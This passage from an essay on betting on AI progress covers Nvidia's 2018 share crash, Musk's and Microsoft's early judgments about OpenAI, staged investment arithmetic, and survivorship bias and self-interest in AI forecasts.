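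The fall had little to do with training compute. Data Center Dynamics attributes it to a cryptocurrency crash that flooded the market with GPUs bought to mine coins, slower sales to video game players in China, and a weak world economy that hurt sales to data centres. An investor who was right about AI's demand for chips could still have lost half their money in three months. Buying after the trend became well known made this worse. Benaich and Hogarth noted in June 2018 that Nvidia's value had already risen tenfold in three years.

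SoftBank bought Nvidia shares again in 2020, then sold its entire stake for a second time in 2025. Its finance chief suggested that it needed the cash for its OpenAI investment, which came to more than $30 billion that year.

### Elon Musk's emails

Musk had given OpenAI less than $45 million, according to OpenAI (2024). On 31 January 2018 he told its leaders that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In early February he wrote that OpenAI's only hope was to attach itself to Tesla, his car company, and that even then it had little chance of acting as a counterweight to Google. He left the board later that month. On 26 December he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant, "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", at 0%, "not 1%". He said that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

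In February 2016, Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind building what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He doubted that a small non-profit could afford to compete, but that doubt was about money, not about when a discovery would come.

Musk was half right about the money. OpenAI did need billions, as its leaders had concluded in 2017, but not immediately. It built GPT-3 and ChatGPT before receiving its first $10 billion investment in January 2023, four years after Musk's email. His prediction also can't be judged strictly, because it applied only if OpenAI's resources did not change dramatically, and they did.

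OpenAI says that it offered Musk shares in its new for-profit arm several times from 2019 onwards and that he declined. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in 2026, so each 1% was worth about $8.5 billion. Musk sued to undo the restructuring, and AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had waited too long to file.

OpenAI published these emails to defend itself, and it chose which ones to include. They are good evidence of what Musk wrote, but OpenAI may have left out messages that would make him look better.

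### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft changed its mind about OpenAI within two years. In 2017 OpenAI asked it for 10,000 servers to train its Dota 2 program. Microsoft executive Jason Zander replied that the deal would cost too much, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents, and OpenAI went to Google instead. In January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI.

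In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Scott (2019) gives much of the reason in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates. Scott had dismissed the laboratories' game-playing programs as stunts. He now called that "a mistake", because the same infrastructure had since produced language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. His engineers had needed about six months to train their own version of BERT, Google's language model, although Google had published the design. By then Google had had a year to use BERT, and one measure of how well its search engine answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points. *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) credits this exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI.

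In the parts of the email that the court released, Scott mentions neither a compute trend nor a date for AGI. He compares what a competitor could already do with what Microsoft could do. Language models were already good enough to be useful by 2019, since BERT was improving a product that people used every day.

Gates still objected and wanted Microsoft to build its own systems. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said OpenAI's cap on investors' profits hardly mattered because it was larger than 90% of public companies. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected most of the return to come from the computing it rented from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft would collect some of that revenue every year, whether or not anyone built AGI.

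Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI* lists Microsoft's later investments in OpenAI as $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. In 2025 Microsoft ended up with 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure. At the 2026 valuation, a 27% stake is worth about $230 billion, or roughly 18 times what Microsoft invested, ignoring any dilution since 2025.

### Strategies that need no date

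In his 2017 talk, Altman described how Y Combinator gives many start-ups a little money, expects most to fail, and puts more time and money into the few that work. The investor doesn't have to know which company will succeed, or when. If each has a 1% chance of success, a fund with 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a fund with 300 has a 95% chance.

When a fund spreads its money across many start-ups, the winner's return has to cover the losses on the rest. If one company in 100 succeeds, after ten years, and the fund needs 30% a year, that company must return almost 1,400 times what the fund invested in it. Very few businesses can grow that much, which is why Cowen's question about a lull was a good one. The calculation also assumes that the companies fail independently. A hundred start-ups that all need computers to understand speech will mostly depend on the same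 breakthrough, so spreading money among them doesn't reduce the risk that it comes late.

Investors can limit their losses by funding a project in stages, as Microsoft did. Suppose a project will need $13 billion, and there is a one-in-five chance that the first billion produces results good enough to continue. An investor who commits in stages spends $3.4 billion on average (1 + 0.2 × 12), compared with $13 billion for one who commits the full amount at the start.

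But good results also raise the share price. If only one project in five achieves them and the others prove worthless, the fair price rises fivefold. The remaining $12 billion then buys only as many shares as $2.4 billion would have bought at the start. The investor who waited has spent about a quarter as much for about a quarter as many shares, so staging has reduced the risk without producing a bargain. To do better, an investor has to agree terms in advance, as Microsoft did in 2019 when it obtained an option to invest a second billion dollars.

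Funding in stages can also distort the work. In 2022, according to an OpenAI executive's notes, the goal people at the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue, because Altman had told them that Microsoft's next investment depended on it. Such a target is easy to check, but a laboratory that had to meet one in 2018 might have dropped language models because they earned nothing.

The third approach is to invest in the companies that supply the growing input. If training compute keeps rising, some company will sell the chips, no matter which laboratory makes the discovery. This approach comes closest to investing in the trend itself, but SoftBank's loss in 2018 illustrates the risk. The share price also depends on the supplier's other customers and on what investors already expect, and the investor must be able to hold the shares through a fall of half or more.

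Acting on a trend also requires choosing the right supplier. Nvidia looks like the obvious choice now because it succeeded. In July 2017, though, Sutskever wanted OpenAI to gain a hardware advantage through new chips, and thought exclusive access to those of a start-up called Cerebras would put it far ahead. In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth listed dozens of companies developing AI chips. One of them, Wave Computing, went bankrupt in 2020, and SoftBank bought another, Graphcore, in 2024.

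### Survivorship and self-interest

Like the famous breakthroughs, these cases are a biased sample, because newspapers rarely publish the emails behind an equally well-reasoned bet on a company that failed. Altman's 2017 talk corrects for this slightly. Besides AI, he named nuclear fusion as a technology that people were neglecting, and thought it was "some single digit number of years" from working. At the end of 2025, more than eight years later, no fusion plant was selling electricity. An investor who had backed both equally would have done very well on AI but would still have been waiting for fusion.

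Altman's claims about picking people are hard to check for a related reason. He told Cowen that, as far as he knew, Y Combinator had never made a big mistake at the interview stage, after meeting perhaps 10,000 companies. He also said the firm likes to fund companies that would not exist without it. If it rejected such a company, the company would not go on to succeed elsewhere, so no one would discover the mistake.

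Investors also gain when others believe in exponential progress, because that belief raises the price of what they own. Benaich and Hogarth declared interests in ten start-ups and eight public companies covered in their 2018 report, including Nvidia. Altman warned Cowen about trusting smart people with an incentive to "hawk their own book", or talk up their own investments. A year later he estimated that only one in 20 or one in 50 start-ups calling themselves "AI-driven" really was, and said venture capitalists often fell for the label.

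OpenAI's leaders also used a forecast to seek investment. In January 2018, Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen" within ten years, and that these people had a "very large appetite" for investing. Five months later he told Congress, which he was not asking for money, that it was unwise to be too confident in either direction. This statement was more cautious than the one to Musk but did not contradict it.

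Pessimists also had interests. When Musk told OpenAI that it was certain to fail on its own, he was proposing that it join Tesla. Someone's motive is a reason to check their claim. Anyone could recalculate OpenAI's compute figures from published papers, but nobody outside the company could check whether AGI was ten years away.
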